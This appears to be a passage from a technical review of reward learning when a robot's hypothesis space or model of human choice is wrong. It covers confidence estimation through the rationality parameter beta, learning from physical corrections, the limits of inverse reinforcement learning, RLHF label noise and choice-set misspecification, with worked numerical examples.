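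Zurek and colleagues observed this difference when they moved a simulated arm along the best path to a goal missing from the robot's hypothesis space. The robot's belief in one of the two goals in that space quickly rose to 1, but its confidence in both stayed low enough to leave the user in control.

They then tested the system with 11 people, most with a technical background, who operated the simulated arm from a keyboard. On a known goal, the method did about as well as a standard assistant that helped more as the arm approached the predicted goal. On an unknown goal and an unknown pouring task, people using the standard assistant had to work against it. With the method, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the standard assistant, and performed about as well as they did with no assistance.

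When beta is below a threshold for every known task, the robot asks for demonstrations and learns a cost function for the new one. After five demonstrations of each task, the robot's assistance reduced the number of key presses on both. It also made the pouring movement more efficient, but it didn't reduce errors in reaching the new goal. This study omitted a whole task. That should be easier to detect than one missing feature, because moving toward an unlisted destination eventually takes the arm away from all the listed ones.

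### Later changes to the method

Other researchers used low confidence to trigger a repair. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot updates its reward as usual while beta is above a threshold and asks the person to teach it a new feature when beta falls below it.

Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the robot may already have the needed feature in a faulty form. Suppose a robot learned to avoid a laptop while a vase was standing on it. If someone then moves the laptop but leaves the vase, the robot doesn't know which object the feature should follow. It can't explain why a person pushes its arm away from the laptop, so its confidence drops, just as it would if it had no such feature. Learning a new feature every time its confidence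 drops would make the list of features grow without limit and encourage false correlations.

The method uses corrections near the moved object to check whether an existing feature relates to it. If one does, the robot extends that feature's training data to cover the new arrangement. It asks the person for new data only if the feature is missing altogether. The method was tested on a simulated seven-joint arm. The diagnosis assumes that low confidence comes from the features and not from a careless push.

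*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applied confidence estimation to Trajectron++, a learned model that forecasts how nearby road users will move. In one scene, a car approaches a junction at 21 metres per second with right of way, and another driver pulls out early. The cars around that driver are standing still, so Trajectron++ predicts that the driver will stay put. With confidence estimation, the approaching car detects the possible collision 47.8 metres from the stop line, a little over two seconds away. Without it, the car detects the danger only 5.83 metres from the line and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. Trajectron++ is a trained network, not a short list of goals, so the idea doesn't depend on hand-written features, although we can't tell from one scene how often it would help.

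Slow computation limited the earlier pedestrian systems, which handled at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that represents possible futures with 8,192 random samples and computes them in parallel on a graphics processor. With five values of beta and ten goals, the program predicts one person's movements about 125 times a second, up to 300 times faster than a plain version on an ordinary processor.

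They ran it on a wheeled robot in a room with up to five people. The widened predictions covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious to move well. To fix this, they assumed that anyone the camera saw standing still would not move fast. They also reported near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. Adjusting beta can widen the predictions when the model fails, but it can't add behaviour that the model leaves out, such as people changing course because of the robot.

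Two recent papers use more than one beta. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own beta, which they estimate from how much that feature varies across the demonstrations rather than from the overall fit. They compare this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either optimised the feature or ignored it. If the distance from the laptop varies as much as it does when ignored, the robot reports that it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. The person then knows which feature needs attention, which a single low beta wouldn't show. But the robot can only measure variation in features it already has, so the test doesn't detect a missing feature.

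*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on a reward inferred from people's comparisons of its answers. The paper gives each comparison its own beta, which is lower where a cognitive bias is likely to have distorted the judgement. If one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 88% at a beta of 1 and 55% at 0.1, so a surprising choice changes the learned reward much less at the lower beta. Beta here measures the expected reliability of the feedback, so a comparison can get a high beta when no bias seems likely, even if the person preferred an answer for a reason that the reward model can't represent.

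## Learning less from physical corrections the robot cannot explain

The joint inference over weights and beta described in the previous section does not need to be fast, because the robot starts learning from a demonstration only after it is over. But when a person pushes a moving arm, the robot works out what she meant while she is still holding it. Bobu and colleagues write that the robot would ideally update its weights and replan its path 60 times a second.

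A grid of candidate weights is too slow for this. With three possible values per weight, ten features give 59,049 combinations before duplicates are removed. The choice formula would also have to sum over every push the person could have given. Each of those pushes bends the arm's current path, so the robot would need new comparison paths after every update. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot first estimate beta from the push alone, then use that estimate to decide how far to change the weights.

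### The standard update

Most robot arms that work in contact with people use impedance control. The arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people usually push on purpose, so a robot should learn from the push instead of treating it as a disturbance. Ten people tried both approaches on a seven-joint arm and spent less time and effort correcting it when it learned from their pushes.

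The robot first estimates the path the person would have preferred by bending its planned path, ξ_R, in the direction of the push:

ξ_D = ξ_R + μA⁻¹u

Here u is the push, measured as torques on the arm's joints at the moment of contact. The number μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend smoothly along the path. The robot then computes ΔΦ, the features of the bent path minus those of the planned one, and changes its weights:

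θ′ = θ − α · ΔΦ

The weights here are costs, so a larger weight on distance from the table makes the arm carry the cup lower. The rule follows from two assumptions. The robot's prior is a normal distribution around its current weights with variance α, and the probability of a bent path is proportional to exp(−θ′ · ΔΦ), so paths that lower the cost are more likely. The most probable new weights maximise

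−θ′ · ΔΦ − ‖θ′ − θ‖² / (2α)

and setting the derivative to zero gives the update.

Suppose a push reduces the table feature from 0.8 to 0.5. If the current weight is 0.2 and α is 1, the new weight is 0.5, and the arm carries the cup lower for the rest of the task. The result is the same whether the person meant to lower the cup or to move it away from her face.

Because people change some features by accident when they correct a robot, Losey and colleagues proposed updating only the feature that changed most. They simulated a noisy person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards herself. She had to correct the arm for an average of 5.24 time steps with the standard update and 3.56 with the restricted one. The restricted update protects known features that a push changes slightly. But if the feature she cares about is missing, the robot still updates whichever known feature changed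 most.

### Estimating beta from wasted effort

Bobu and colleagues assume that people don't push harder than they need to. If a much smaller push would have changed the robot's features in the same way, the person was probably trying to change something else.

To measure the wasted effort, the robot searches for the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same features:

minimise ‖u*‖² subject to Φ(ξ_R + μA⁻¹u*) = Φ(ξ_D)

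In the choice formula, the penalty for a push is θ · Φ(ξ_D) + λ‖u‖², where λ sets how much effort counts. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides what features she wants and then chooses a push that achieves them. All the pushes she chooses between then have the same θ · Φ(ξ_D), so this term cancels and only effort is left. The robot can therefore estimate beta without knowing the weights θ.

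The formula still contains a sum over all the alternative pushes. Bobu and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian approximation centred on u*, which gives

log P(u | β) ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, or 7 for a seven-joint arm. The most probable beta is the one at which the derivative is zero:

−λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + k / (2β) = 0

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

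Zurek and colleagues later used a formula of the same form for shared autonomy, replacing wasted effort with the excess cost of a path.

Suppose k and λ are both 1, and only the downward part of a push changes the cup's height. The person pushes with a squared effort of 4. If her push is 9 degrees away from straight down, a downward push with a squared effort of 3.9 would have had the same effect on the height. Beta is then 1 / (2 × 0.1), or 5. If her push is 60 degrees away from straight down, a squared effort of 1 would have been enough, and beta is 1 / (2 × 3), or about 0.17.

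### From beta to a smaller update

The robot still has to determine which values of beta are low. Bobu and colleagues introduce a hidden variable, E, which is 1 if some weights in the hypothesis space explain the push and 0 if none do. To link E to beta, they told people what to correct and recorded their pushes. The researchers knew whether the robot had the relevant feature, so they could label each push as explained or unexplained. They fitted one chi-squared distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the betas of the explained pushes and another to those of the unexplained pushes.

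They did this separately for each feature, because people tend to change several at once by accident. The value of λ doesn't affect the result as long as the robot uses the same one during calibration and afterwards, because changing λ rescales every beta by the same factor.

When someone pushes the arm during a task, the robot starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule to calculate p, the probability that the push is explained given its beta. The new update is

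θ′ = θ − α · w · ΔΦ

w = p · exp(−θ′ · ΔΦ) / (p · exp(−θ′ · ΔΦ) + (1 − p) · N(ΔΦ))

N(ΔΦ) is the density of the feature change if the push had nothing to do with the robot's features. Bobu and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on zero, with a precision ν that the designer sets. Because θ′ appears on both sides of the equation, the robot solves it numerically. When p is 1, w is also 1 and the rule is the standard update, but when p is 0 the weights do not change.

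Two pushes in the table each reduce the table feature from 0.8 to 0.5. The calibration figures are invented. A beta of 5 is nine times as likely for an explained push as for an unexplained one, and a beta of 0.17 is eight times as likely for an unexplained push as for an explained one. N(ΔΦ) is 0.81, which corresponds to a ν of 5.6.

| Update | Beta | p | w | New table weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
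| Standard, either push | Not estimated | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| New rule, little wasted effort | 5 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| New rule, much wasted effort | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The wasteful push still moves the weight slightly. About seven such pushes, each changing the feature by the same amount, would move it as far as one standard update.

If the designer sets ν very small or very large, N(ΔΦ) approaches zero, w approaches 1, and the robot learns from every push. Raising ν from 5.6 to 100 in this example reduces N(ΔΦ) to 0.0007, so the wasteful push changes the weight by almost the full amount. Bobu and colleagues recommend using the labelled pushes to set ν so that explained pushes change the weights and unexplained ones barely change them.

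Even this method doesn't reach 60 updates a second, because planning a new path takes too long. The robot ignores further forces until it finishes an update. In practice, the person keeps pushing until she feels the arm change course.

### Testing beta on recorded pushes

Bobu and colleagues first checked whether beta separates explained pushes from unexplained ones. They asked 12 people to correct a robot arm once per movement as it carried a cup. They told each person to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person's body, or its angle. The arm followed a fixed path and learned nothing during these sessions.

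Afterwards, the researchers calculated beta as if the robot had known only some of the features. The same push could therefore be explained by one set of features but not by another, so differences between people could not have caused a difference in beta.

Beta was close to zero for unexplained pushes and significantly higher on average for explained ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It varied widely among explained pushes because some people corrected the arm more efficiently than others. Bobu and colleagues don't report how often a cut-off on beta would misclassify a push.

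The unexplained pushes also changed the robot's known features enough that a robot using the standard update would have learned from those changes.

### Testing the update on a moving arm

For the second study, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people who had never used the robot, 10 of them with a technical background. In a two-by-two design, the robot used either the standard update or the new one, and it either had or lacked the feature that the person was asked to correct. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair.

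Before each task, participants saw the faulty movement and the movement they were supposed to teach. They practised once and then completed two recorded rounds with each version of the robot, without knowing how either worked. In the tasks with a missing feature, the researchers told them to correct any unwanted changes the robot made along the way.

The main measure was regret, defined here as the difference between the features of the ideal path and those of the path the arm took. The researchers also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, since this is large when a robot keeps learning and unlearning the same thing.

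| Measure | Feature missing | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the new update (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights | Lower with the new update (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

A p-value of 0.9991 means average regret was nearly the same for both versions when the feature was present. With 12 people, the study could still have missed a small loss.

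When the feature was missing, neither update let the robot learn what the person was trying to teach. The new update had lower regret because it disrupted the rest of the movement less. In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. The standard update taught the robot a false preference about height and made the arm's path oscillate, while the new update kept the path smooth.

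The survey results fit this explanation. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new update (p = 0.0046), such as having to undo their own corrections. Their ratings of how well the robot completed the task did not differ significantly (p = 0.348), nor did their ratings of how well it understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). (The paper gives the unintended-learning result as F(1,7) = 9.15, which would correspond to a p-value of about 0.02. That is weaker evidence but still below the usual threshold of 0.05.)

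The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same two studies of corrections, so the 2020 results are not a replication.

### The costs of caution

If the robot ignores a person's push that moved the cup away from her face, the arm returns to its old path when she lets go, and she has to push it again or keep holding it. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a robot should ideally detect that a feature is missing and also identify it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when beta is low.

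Someone also has to collect and label the calibration pushes, and Bobu and colleagues have no automatic way to do this. The unexplained pushes in their user study concerned the cup's height and angle, and people had already corrected both in the calibration sessions. The study therefore doesn't show how well the fitted distributions work for an objective that the designer never thought of, which is the case the method is meant for.

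The robot can also reject a valid correction. A person who wants the cup lower may push at an awkward angle because of where she is sitting, or push diagonally to lower the cup and move it away from the laptop at the same time. Suppose the downward and sideways parts of the diagonal push each have a squared effort of 1. Because the robot estimates beta separately for each feature, it counts the sideways part as wasted effort for the table feature and the downward part as wasted effort for the laptop feature. With k and λ at 1, beta is 0.5 for both features, although she wasted no effort.

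In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested how much this kind of caution impairs learning when the robot has every relevant feature. In that setting, the robot loses useful information whenever it ignores a valid correction. The StROL method trains a neural network on simulated corrections and uses it to adjust the standard update, so that a wider range of clumsy pushes leads to the right weights. They compared it with Bobu and colleagues' method and with the rule that updates one feature at a time.

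Twelve people taught a real robot arm three ways of carrying a cup near a plate and a pitcher. With StROL, they spent significantly less time correcting the arm, and regret was significantly lower than with either alternative. With both alternatives, some people corrected the arm for a long time without much improvement, and others gave up after a few pushes. Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot that learns only from nearly optimal pushes may learn nothing from a very noisy person.

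Part of StROL's advantage came from its training, which included the preferences behind two of the three tasks. In simulations of a robot arm where the training preferences were wrong, StROL did not differ significantly from the method of Bobu and colleagues. The comparison also can't show the benefit of ignoring unexplained pushes, since no features were missing.

### Getting more information from a correction

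Other researchers try to make corrections less ambiguous, so that the robot has less reason to ignore them. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) let people speak while they push. If a driver turns the wheel and says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model marks the cone feature as relevant and suggests how its weight should change. The robot combines this with the push and leaves the weights of unmarked features almost unchanged. In simulated driving and manipulation, the method reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from pushes alone. But the language model can mark only features on the robot's list, so it cannot mark the relevant feature if someone says "keep it away from me" and the list has no feature for the speaker's body.

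In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the person move objects while the robot's motion stays fixed. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture and its distance from the table edge, whereas moving the laptop changes only the laptop's position. They tested this with a cup next to the laptop. When the arm was moved, none of their models could learn that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop was moved instead, a model with hand-built measures of the relation between arm and objects learned a feature close to the correct one. The researchers generated all the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

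When someone intervenes is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn how people value a robot's behaviour. Comparing the corrected path with the one it replaced was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and the robot's behaviour before the correction helped predict when they would intervene. Timing might help with an unexplained push, because the robot could look for what had been getting worse just before it. However, the candidate goals in the goal inference test were positions on a fixed grid, so the test doesn't show whether timing can reveal an objective missing from the robot's hypothesis space.

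## What poor fit cannot tell apart

A low beta means that a robot's candidate rewards predict a person's choices badly, but the robot can't determine the cause from beta alone. The person may want something that none of the candidates includes. She may be careless or unskilled at showing what she wants, or she may choose by a rule that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe. The robot needs a new feature in the first case, more data in the second and a better model of her choices in the third. A wrong assumption about her options can also lower beta.

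### Three people who give the same answers

Suppose a robot repeatedly shows a person a low path and a high path for the cup, in random order, and asks which she prefers. The robot's only feature is closeness to the table, and the low path scores 1 higher on it. She picks the low path 60% of the time, so the best-fitting beta is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Very different people could give these answers. A careless person wants the cup low but often picks the wrong path. A hasty person also wants it low, but in 80% of trials she picks whichever path the robot shows first, and compares the two paths only in the rest. A third person wants the cup away from her body and never makes a mistake. Her chair is beside the low path in 40% of trials and beside the high path in the other 60%.

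| How often she picks the low path | Careless | Hasty | Wants the cup away from her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chair beside the low path | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Chair beside the high path | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Low path shown first | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| High path shown first | 60% | 20% | 60% |

If the robot records only which path she picked, and the chair and the order vary at random, the three people produce identical data, and even a million answers would not separate them. The robot could detect the hasty habit by also recording the order, and the missing objective by recording the chair. Carelessness is harder to establish, because choices that look random may always depend on something else the robot doesn't record.

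Inferring beta can't distinguish the three people, since the robot infers 0.41 for all of them. Steinhardt and Evans's procrastination example shows how a systematic habit can look like noise. A perfectly rational Alice would write her paper on the first day or not at all. While she delays, the model infers that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it on the last possible day, the model's estimate of how much she cares returns almost to its starting value, because the model attributes all her choices to a high level of noise.

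A wrong model of choice can also distort the inferred reward without producing a low beta. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people to compare learners that had correct models of various biases with one that always assumed Boltzmann choice and a beta of 10. The wrong assumption caused far more error in the inferred reward than the biases themselves. Some biases made the reward easier to infer when the learner modeled them correctly. In one grid world, a short-sighted person sees at most four steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. The Boltzmann learner can explain her path only by inferring that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one.

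### When annotators disagree

Language model developers face the same ambiguity when they train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour a detailed answer over a brief one. Some annotators may have made mistakes, or 60% of them may have had a beginner in mind and the rest an expert. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first case label noise and the second preference ambiguity, in which several answers are valid under different user intentions. A reward model given only the question and the answers fits the same reward gap of 0.41 in both cases, so it scores the detailed answer higher for everyone, including experts.

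*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in public preference datasets and finds that noise is pervasive regardless of the labels' source. It also observes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. An estimated noise rate can therefore include labels that were correct for an intention the prompt left out, and a method that discounts those labels would discard the evidence that something was missing.

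An unmodelled preference would make apparent errors depend on the features of the options. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that existing denoising algorithms had difficulty detecting errors of this kind in simulated control tasks.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a richer noise model, such as one with separate parameters for each annotator, wouldn't solve the problem. It distinguishes four types of response and holds that they need different treatments, which extra noise parameters can't provide. Averaging more judgements may also fail to remove inconsistencies that depend systematically on the conditions under which people answer. This argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how much disagreement comes from missing context. Researchers could measure that by collecting the same comparisons with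 and without the context.

### A good fit with the wrong reward

The opposite error goes undetected, as when the person was concerned about their body and the robot arm inferred a concern about the laptop. In a starker example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time, which is better than a model with the right goal that mispredicts two of the days.

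Reward models for language can make this kind of mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built pairs of answers that isolated surface features such as length, then compared the preferences of trained models with those of people. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favour what people slightly disliked. The paper links this to biases in the training data. Where such a feature predicts the training labels, relying on it improves the fit, so the mistake would raise the model's score on similar data.

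### Why a richer hypothesis space hides omissions

Adding candidate rewards to the hypothesis space makes it more likely to include the right one, but also makes it more likely that a wrong one will fit the person's input. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a more expressive space will more easily mistake a missing objective for slight noise in that input.

With no restriction on the reward, misfit can disappear completely. Let π(a | s) be the probability that a person takes action a in state s, and define

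r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

For a single choice with beta at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

exp(log π(a | s)) / Σ exp(log π(a′ | s)) = π(a | s)

because the probabilities in the denominator sum to 1. This works for any behaviour that gives every action some probability. In the cup example, the low path gets a reward of log 0.6, or −0.51, and the high path gets −0.92. These rewards reproduce the 60% exactly, whether the person is careless, hasty or worried about her face.

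*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the same reward also works for sequences of choices. In the standard model, the future value of a state is the logarithm of the denominator above. That denominator is 1, so every state has a future value of zero, and each choice depends only on its immediate reward. If people don't choose by this model, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be what they want.

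Many other rewards fit equally well. For any function c that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ · E[c(s′)]

produces the same behaviour, where s′ is the next state and γ is the rate at which future reward loses value. Economists often choose among these rewards by fixing the value of some reference action, such as doing nothing. That choice rests on knowledge from outside the behavioural data.

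Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting rewards of this logarithmic form is equivalent to fitting the behaviour directly by maximum likelihood. A learner that uses such rewards in effect copies the person without finding out what she was trying to achieve. For rewards built from a fixed list of features, they also prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. This holds even when no candidate matches the expert, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting candidate, so more demonstrations do not narrow the gap between that candidate and the truth.

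### When more varied data helps

Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with an expressive hypothesis space will need much more input, and more varied input. Each demonstration may fit some candidate, but eventually no single candidate fits them all.

A counting argument shows why this can work even with unrestricted rewards. Suppose a person acts in two environments with the same 10 states and 4 actions, but the actions lead to different places in each. Her behaviour in each environment is described by 40 log-probabilities. One reward can explain both behaviours only if the functions c for the two environments account for all 40 differences between the behaviours, and these functions have at most 20 adjustable numbers in total. Most pairs of behaviours therefore can't come from a single reward, so misfit can be detected again.

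The variation has to separate the missing consideration from the known ones. A hundred demonstrations with different cups won't help if the laptop always stands in front of the person. The robot also has to record what varies. In the example with two paths, the chair moved from trial to trial, but a robot that didn't record its position saw only a 60% preference. When misfit does appear, the reward and the model of choice can't both be right, but the robot still can't tell which one is wrong.

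*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses varied environments for a different purpose. Its method chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, and it learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The main analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's beta. Under those assumptions, varied environments can determine the weights, but they don't test whether the features are sufficient.

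### From a wrong model of the person to a wrong reward

A small error in the model of how people choose can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that it is possible to construct small biases in behaviour that make the reward error arbitrarily large. They also identified conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They checked these results in discrete and continuous control tasks, with simulated and human data.

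An invented example with one unknown weight shows how both results can hold. The weight on the cup's distance from the person has a true value of 1, and beta is 1. When two paths differ by 1 on this feature, she should pick the further one 73.1% of the time. If a bias raises that by 2.25 percentage points, the learner infers a weight of 1.12. When the paths differ by only 0.01, she should pick the further one 50.25% of the time. The same bias raises this to 52.5%, and the learner infers a weight of 10. The error grows without limit as the paths become more alike.

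Many of Hong and colleagues' results assume strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of the data curves downwards by at least a fixed amount as the weights change. This assumption rules out the second situation. In the example, the curvature is d² · p(1 − p), where d is the difference between the paths and p is the probability of picking the further one. It is 0.197 for the first pair of paths and 0.000025 for the second. With as little curvature as the second pair has, very different weights explain the choices almost equally well, so a slight bias determines which weights fit best.

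Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity holds in typical cases. They also object to assuming that a single reward fits the data best and to comparing rewards by ordinary numerical distance. The example supports the last objection. If the person cares only about distance, weights of 1 and 10 rank every path identically, so the large error is harmless. If she also wants short paths, a weight of 10 could send the cup on a long detour.

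Skalse and Abate instead use distance measures that limit how much worse the outcome can be when a machine acts on the wrong reward. In their framework, the learner finds a reward that explains the observed behaviour exactly under its own model of behaviour. They call a model robust to an error only if, among other conditions, the person never does anything that the model rules out. Their analysis also allows every reward over the recorded states and actions, so the errors they study come from the model of behaviour, and a test for poor fit would miss them.

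They find that the standard models tolerate some errors but are very sensitive to others. Even a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of where actions lead, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a person discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per step and is equally likely to choose a reward of 1 now or a prize in 100 steps. The prize is worth 2.73 to her on arrival. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.999 fits her choices perfectly but infers that the prize is worth 1.11. If the learner then chooses for her between 1.5 now and the same prize in 10 steps, it takes the 1.5, although the delayed prize is worth 2.47 to her.

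### Separating values from irrationality

A learner could try to infer both a person's reward and how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine both. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. For every reward and every behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. So even knowing what she does in every situation does not rule out any reward.

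Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and planner, and find that some absurd explanations are simple by this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed list of responses. In another, she wants only to do exactly what she does. Writing down either one takes little more than a description of her behaviour. A reasonable explanation would also need to specify her biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it more complex than the absurd ones.

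Critics reply that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics. A set of laws could simply list every event in the history of the universe, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the real laws. Critics add that a reasonable account of a person may be complex and still be the simplest way to generate her behaviour, since the brain that produces it is complex too. These replies weaken the conjecture, for which Armstrong and Mindermann offer mainly qualitative support.

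Their argument about reversed rewards is harder to answer. If we reverse the reward in any explanation and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is the same and the description is only slightly longer. In the Boltzmann formula, this changes the sign of both beta and the reward, which leaves their product unchanged. The person who picks the low path 60% of the time may want the cup low and have a beta of 0.41, or want it high and have a beta of −0.41. Bobu and colleagues exclude the second reading by allowing only non-negative values of beta, a sensible restriction that no observation of her choices could have justified.

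Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The robot's designer can add another by giving the person a known goal. If the designer asks her to keep the cup low and she picks the low path every time, carelessness and haste no longer explain her earlier choices, and a missing objective becomes much more likely. The test works only if she follows the instruction and chooses as carefully for the designer's goal as for her own.

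## Wrong assumptions about the options a person had

A robot can learn the wrong reward even when the right one is in its hypothesis space and the person chooses perfectly, because it also has to assume which options the person had. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who bought flashy, expensive peanuts only because she never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both could wrongly infer that she prefers the expensive one.

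Suppose the robot starts with two candidate rewards that it considers equally likely. Under the true one, the cheap pack is worth 2 more to her than the flashy one, and under the false one it is worth 2 less. If the robot knew that she had noticed only the flashy pack, her purchase of it would have a probability of 1 under both candidates, and the robot would learn nothing. If it assumes that she saw both packs, the Boltzmann formula with a beta of 1 gives her purchase a probability of 0.12 under the true reward and 0.88 under the false one. After three such purchases, the robot gives the true reward a probability of 0.25%.

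By then the robot also has almost no reason to ask her, because it estimates that even an answer that settled the matter would be worth only 0.0025 × 2, or 0.005. But if it held up both packs, she would pick the cheap one, and each such answer would multiply the odds in favour of the true reward by about 7. The robot knows her options in a comparison like this, whereas Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may guess them wrongly when it learns from demonstrations. A few answers are enough here because the true reward is among the robot's hypotheses. If it were missing, no number of answers would lead the robot to it.

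### Five classes of error

Freedman and colleagues call this error choice-set misspecification. They classify it by how the robot's assumed set of options differs from the person's real one, and by whether she had the best option in either set. She had it in class A, while in class B only the robot's set contains it. Each class is numbered 1 if the robot's set only leaves out options she had, 2 if it only adds options she lacked, and 3 if it does both. There is no class B1, because a set that only leaves out options can't contain one she lacked.

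In the table, each option is a number x with a reward of θ · x. The robot assigns equal probability to θ = +1 and θ = −1, and beta is 1. The true θ is +1, and the person picks x = 1, the best option she has.

| Class | Her options | Options the robot assumes | Belief in +1 with her real options | Belief in +1 with the assumed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| A2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
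| A3 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| B2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| B3 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the robot assumes she turned down 2 to take 1. Her choice is the worst option in the assumed set, so the robot infers that she wants x to be low. After five such choices, it assigns 99% probability to this, although she actually wants x to be high.

### The gridworld experiments

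Freedman and colleagues tested the five classes in four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and can move one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally. The episode ends when it reaches the goal in the bottom right corner or after 35 steps. The reward depends on how much lava the agent touches, whether it reaches the goal, and how many steps it takes. The robot is given the goal's weight, 2, and starts with a uniform prior over the other two weights. The true weights are always among its candidates.

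For each world, the researchers collected every path that is optimal under at least one candidate reward. They then drew random pairs of sets from these paths, six pairs for each class in each world. One set in each pair was the person's real options, and the other was the options the robot assumed she had. The simulated person always demonstrated the best path in her real set. The robot formed one belief using the real set and another using the assumed set, and planned a path from each.

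Regret here is the true reward the robot earns when it is right about the person's options minus the true reward it earns when it is wrong about them. It can be negative, since a wrong assumption sometimes happens to bring the robot's belief closer to the truth.

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Typical effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.040 | 0.49 | Too confident |
| A2 | −0.040 | 0.49 | Not confident enough |
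| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | Too confident |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | Not confident enough |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | No clear tendency |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad results. The worst had a regret of 24.7, in a world where reaching the goal is worth only 2. Each class has only 24 results, so that one accounts for about half the mean. The experiment shows that B3 can be catastrophic, but it gives only a rough idea of how bad it is on average.

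In one example, a person dislikes both lava and long paths, but has only two poor paths to choose from, and she demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. In a B2 case, the robot assumes she could choose from both of these paths and some shorter ones that touch as much lava as the one she chose. It infers correctly that she dislikes lava, but wrongly that she likes long paths. In a B3 case, the robot leaves out her other path and assumes that all her alternatives were shorter and touched less lava than the path she chose. It wrongly infers that she likes both lava and long paths.

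This complete reversal cannot happen if the assumed set includes every option she had and at least two of those options differed in value. The set then includes something worse than what she chose.

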